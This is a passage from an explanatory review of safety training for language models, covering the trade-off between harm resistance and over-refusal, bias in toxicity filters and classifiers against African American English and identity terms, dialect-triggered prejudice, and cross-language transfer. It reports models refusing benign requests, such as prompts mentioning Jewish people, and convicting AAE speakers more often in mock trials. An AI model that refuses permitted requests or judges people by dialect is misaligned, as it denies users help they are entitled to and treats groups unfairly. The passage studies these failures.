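| Training | Harmful requests resisted | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning and programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 0.2% | 62.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 88.3% | 22.8% | 57.3 |
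| Reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 13.4% | 60.0 |
| Self-distillation | 83.5% | 6.8% | 60.5 |
| Selective self-distillation | 91.2% | 6.2% | 61.7 |

In self-distillation, a copy of the model is given safety instructions and serves as the teacher, while the model in training learns to make the same predictions without them. The instructions also change the teacher's style, so ordinary self-distillation alters many predictions that have nothing to do with safety. Selective self-distillation trains the model only on tokens where the teacher shifts towards caution, such as "But" or "illegal". It uses about seven tokens per reply instead of about 650.

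This prevented most of the loss in reasoning. A 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model lost no reasoning ability, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.4% to 14.6%. Ordinary self-distillation raised them only to 5.4%, though the model resisted far fewer harmful requests. Protecting a model's skills therefore doesn't necessarily prevent over-refusal.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

For some requests, a model can't be both harmless and fully helpful. If someone wants a racist insult to send to a neighbour, a reply that fully satisfies them is harmful, and better training data won't change that. The two goals also conflict when a request is ambiguous and the model can't tell good intentions from bad. As in Gupta and Tanwisuth's analysis of system prompts, a model with a fixed ability to separate safe requests from unsafe ones can refuse fewer safe requests only by answering more unsafe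 ones.

But training can improve that ability, and current models are far from any common limit. On *OR-Bench*, Qwen-2.5-7B refused far fewer harmless prompts than Llama-3-8B, a model of similar size, and complied with no more of the harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal and compliance rates varied less within a family of models than between families. They take this to suggest that the training after pretraining matters more than size or architecture. But they compared finished models, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the data.

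Xue and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence, because they changed only the helpful examples. Much of the over-refusal disappeared, so poor data had caused that part. But when they replaced the 248 cleaned-up requests with vaguer versions, the model refused 55% to 60% of everyday requests instead of 21%, and answered about 4% of harmful ones instead of 8%. Some trade-off therefore remained even with much better data.

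The evidence therefore suggests that poor training causes much of the over-refusal in these tests, and that a smaller conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness would remain whatever the training data. Partial answers can reduce that conflict, because when the user's intent is unclear, the model can still give the part of the answer that would be safe either way.

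## Do the methods protect all groups and languages equally?

A model with a low average refusal rate can still refuse questions about one group far more often than questions about another. A method that works well in English may be much less effective in Hindi. Most of the methods depend on human judgements of what is toxic, either directly or through a classifier, so errors in those judgements can affect everything the model writes.

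### How a labelling error spreads

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two sources of error in toxicity datasets. Annotators often misjudge African American English (AAE), a dialect many Black Americans speak, because they don't know it. Abusers also often target minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear disproportionately in toxic comments, and a classifier learns to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

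Welbl and colleagues scored tweets with Perspective, which classified 27.9% of those in African American English (AAE) as toxic, compared with 15.4% of those in the English more typical of white users. The two sets of tweets didn't match in meaning, so differences in subject matter may explain part of the gap.

GeDi can pass such an error on to a language model because it compares how likely each token is in clean and in toxic text. Suppose "gay" accounts for 1 token in 1,000 in the clean training comments and 5 in 1,000 in the toxic ones. If "gay" comes next, GeDi calculates a probability of 0.001/(0.001 + 0.005), or 0.17, that the text is clean, compared with 0.5 for a neutral word. The odds of "gay" then fall to a third, even in a sentence about someone's gay brother, unless GeDi's small model has learned that the context is harmless. GeDi also raises this probability to a power, ω, which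 controls how strong the effect is. With ω = 0.3 the odds fall by about 28%, but with the default of 30 they fall by a factor of about 200 trillion.

The error arises differently in other methods. A word list that includes "gay" blocks the word in every sentence. A filter on the training data removes harmless documents that contain the word, so the model learns from fewer of them. In RLHF, the reward model can give a good reply a lower score because of its dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models were about 4% less accurate on AAE texts and often scored standard English higher. A model trained with DPO learns the same preference if a biased labeller or classifier chose the better reply in each pair.

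### Texts that models became worse at predicting

Xu and colleagues applied four methods to GPT-2 medium: further training on clean text, PPLM, GeDi and an output filter. They measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in African American English, on standard English versions of the same tweets, and on tweets that mentioned minority identities.

PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the standard English tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. This means that the probability the model gave each correct token fell, on average, to a little under half its former value in the first group and to under a quarter in the second. Untreated GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on AAE as on standard English, and at GeDi's strongest setting it was almost 400 times as high. For their main comparison, Xu and colleagues had to lower GeDi's ω to 0.3 because the default made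 perplexity nearly infinite.

Crowdworkers also compared the treated models' continuations with those of plain GPT-2, using 50 openings in each dialect. Every method reduced toxicity, but writing quality fell more in AAE, especially in staying on topic. Crowdworkers judged GeDi's continuations more on-topic than GPT-2's only half as often for AAE openings as for standard English ones. GeDi continued one AAE tweet with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

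Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of this damage may have come from training the methods on online comments and testing them on tweets. AAE tweets may differ from those comments more than standard English tweets do, which would widen the gap between the dialects even without any labelling error.

Welbl and colleagues found similar damage after pretraining a model on filtered documents. The filtering introduced biases that the unfiltered model didn't have. Without filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering raised both losses, but more for women. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted them better than sentences about European Americans.

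The filtered model also wrote less toxic text after tweets in either dialect, but Perspective and human raters disagreed about whether a gap remained:

| Model | Toxicity probability, AAE | Toxicity probability, white-aligned | Human rating, AAE | Human rating, white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Filtered | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The human ratings run from 0 to 1 and cover only 100 samples per figure, so they can't rule out a small difference. Still, much of the gap in the Perspective scores may come from Perspective itself.

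Filtering also changed which outputs Perspective flagged. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's flagged outputs and 30.2% of the filtered model's. This share could rise even if the filtered model didn't write the word more often, because false alarms make up a larger share of flagged text as real abuse becomes rarer. One of the researchers checked 50 continuations and judged 34% toxic, 32% false alarms and the rest unclear.

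Perplexity can miss this kind of bias altogether. An output filter leaves the model's predictions alone, yet it could discard nearly every text about women. Welbl and colleagues calculated how little such a filter could change the average loss. Suppose the filter accepts any text with a probability of at least ε. Each text's probability after filtering is then at least ε times what it was before, so for a text of *n* tokens the loss per token can rise by at most

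$$\frac{-\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

Even if the filter accepts only one in 100 million texts about women, the loss on a 100-token text rises by at most 0.18. A large rise in loss for one group is therefore evidence of bias, but a small rise doesn't show that a method is fair.

Some loss may be deliberate. Welbl and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't write reclaimed slurs, because it doesn't belong to any of the groups that have reclaimed them. That is reasonable for a chatbot's own replies, but less so when a member of the group asks for help editing a post. Xu and colleagues warn about models that avoid whole subjects, citing Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

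### Refusals and abuse by group in the 2026 audit

Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of benign *ToxiGen* prompts overall, but 16.32% of those mentioning Jewish people and 11.52% of those mentioning Latinos. The older Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, in case the reply seemed discriminatory.

The models also blocked abuse of some groups less reliably than others. Airavata complied with 8.99% of abusive prompts about mental disability, about twice its overall rate of 4.22%. But it was the only model for which mental disability was clearly the worst category, and its rate for physical disability, 3.95%, was slightly below its overall rate. DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest rate on mental disability (0.05%) and its highest on prompts about Jewish people (0.59%). Al Hasan and Biswas's figures therefore don't support their conclusion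 that models in general protect disabled people less well.

Many of the other differences in harmful compliance are based on a small number of replies. *ToxiGen* has about 9,700 abusive prompts per group on average, so Llama-3.1-8B's rates of 0.05% for LGBTQ people and 0.20% for women represent about 5 and 19 replies. With differences this small, a different judge model could easily change which group looks worst protected. The refusal figures are more reliable because they involve many more replies.

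### Prejudice that dialect triggers

A model that never insults anyone can still treat people unequally. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models a text in AAE or standard English and had them describe the speaker, without mentioning race. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". For each trait *t*, they compared the probabilities after *N* matched pairs:

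$$q(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{p(t \mid \text{AAE text } i)}{p(t \mid \text{standard text } i)}$$

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.02 after the AAE text and 0.01 after the standard one, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the average. A positive average means the model associates the trait more strongly with AAE.

To see what feedback training changes, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. The table shows how favourable the models' strongest stereotypes were, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

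| What the prompt revealed | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Race, by name | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Stereotypes about African Americans became much more positive when the prompt named the group, but stereotypes triggered by dialect barely changed. This is likely because labellers recognise open racism and mark it down, while common preference datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of both dialects equally. Hofmann and colleagues also warn that feedback-trained models have stronger covert prejudice, but the increase between these two models was small enough to be due to chance.

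The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said or written, the models convicted 68.7% of AAE speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of AAE speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. They also matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. Nobody should use a language model as a judge, but an employer could plausibly use one to screen applicants' social media posts.

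GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 differ in more than feedback training. To better isolate its effect, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using DPO, ORPO and the reinforcement learning method RLOO. None of the three changed the covert stereotypes much. Before this training, Llama 3 associated both very bad and very good traits with AAE and neutral ones with standard English, which differs from the pattern Hofmann and colleagues describe.

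Barnhart and colleagues had GPT-3.5 translate about 75,000 of the comparisons into African American English, but training on these didn't remove the pattern either. They adjusted only a small set of added weights, so more extensive training might do more. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3, which went through far more training, treated good and bad traits more evenly but associated nearly all of them more strongly with standard English.

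Newer models still show dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the AAE tweets worse, and the gap grew when they saw both versions side by side, as they would when ranking job applicants. Naming the dialect in the prompt widened it further. Differences between the experiments may explain why this seems to contradict the earlier finding that models are positive about African Americans when a prompt names them. Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group without showing any dialect, while Kondapally and colleagues showed the dialect and labelled it.

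Kondapally and colleagues also tried prompts that asked for unbiased ratings. These helped in most cases, but the results varied with the wording and from run to run. Fine-tuning Llama to give each AAE tweet the score it had given the standard version reduced the gap for several traits, including intelligence and politeness. The improvement was less consistent when the model was given the two versions side by side. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so the size of the problem in those models is unknown.

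### From English to other languages

Training on English pairs alone can reduce toxicity in other languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained several multilingual models with DPO on Lee and colleagues' 24,576 English pairs. They then tested the models on toxic openings in 17 languages, generating 25 continuations per opening.

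| Model | Toxicity probability before | After | Perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 | 18.3 |

The larger models probably improved less because Li and colleagues trained under 2% of their weights, whereas they trained all of mGPT's.

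The transfer works because the model handles several languages with some of the same neurons. In mGPT, Li and colleagues found 36 neurons that became active before toxic text in many languages and made words for the same idea more likely in each. Reducing these neurons' activity cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. This shows that the neurons can control toxicity, but it doesn't show that DPO works mainly through them. In the English experiments by Yang and colleagues, toxic neurons explained little of DPO's effect in some larger models.

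mGPT's toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. These languages also had the least pretraining text, so the model may represent them less like English. Li and colleagues tested this by checking how often mGPT's internal numbers for a sentence were closest to those for its English translation. Toxicity generally fell more in languages with more correct matches, with a correlation of 0.73.

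Refusals transfer less well between languages. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which English safety training gave only limited protection against malicious instructions in other languages, including Chinese, which has plenty of training text. A model may therefore avoid continuing an insult in Chinese but still write one when a user asks for it. Li and colleagues' own test covered only languages that Perspective supports and did not separately measure insults specific to one culture.

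### When the scoring tool misreads a language

Perspective gives German text higher toxicity scores than its English translation. For *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) translated 10,000 German tweets about Covid vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German version typically scored 0.085 higher. A platform that removed everything scoring above 0.7 would have deleted about ten times as many tweets in German as in English translation.

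Italian tweets scored about the same before and after machine translation into English, which makes it less likely that translation softened the German. Nogara and colleagues also found inflated scores for German Wikipedia summaries, which are rarely rude. A few exact scores accounted for more than 10% of all German results, which suggests a fault inside the classifier.

This fault in the scoring tool can make a language model look more toxic in German than it is. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write insults from 20 prompts in 18 languages. The German insults had an average toxicity score of 0.602 on Perspective, compared with 0.406 for the English ones, and the researchers urged OpenAI to investigate why German was so toxic. But when they translated the German insults into English, the average fell to 0.395, close to the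 0.387 for English insults put through the same process. With ten other prompts, German still scored higher after translation (0.357 against 0.251), so the scoring tool may not explain the whole difference.

### Taking each method into a new language

The evidence on transfer between languages is strongest for DPO. For RLHF, Li and colleagues cite two results, neither about offensive text. In one study, an English reward model worked for summaries in other languages. In the other, preference training on mostly English data worsened answers to questions in other languages.

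| Method | What carries over from English | What to check in the new language |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Possibly the reward model's preferences | Whether native speakers agree with its rankings, including for dialects |
| DPO | Much of the reduction in toxic continuations, if the model represents the language much like English | Toxic continuations and refusals, separately |
| Token penalisation | Almost nothing from a word list; steering methods usually need toxic and clean text in the language | Whether the penalties miss local insults or block harmless words |
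| Prompting | The instruction, if the model understands it and knows the local insults | The same instruction in English and in the local language |

A word list written for one language can penalise harmless words in another. "Dick", for example, is an insult in English but the ordinary German word for "thick" or "fat". To adapt steering methods such as DExperts to a new language, researchers usually translate toxic English examples, so the model trained on them may never see insults that exist only in that language.

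A proper check needs prompts written by native speakers, because translated prompts have the same gap. It also needs harmless prompts about each group, to measure over-refusal, and matched texts in different dialects. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% and a 2% rate of abuse, at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 2,300 replies per group. Covering *ToxiGen*'s 13 groups in 17 languages would take more than 500,000 replies for each model. A classifier would have to score most of them, so native speakers would first need to check its scores against their own ratings in every language.
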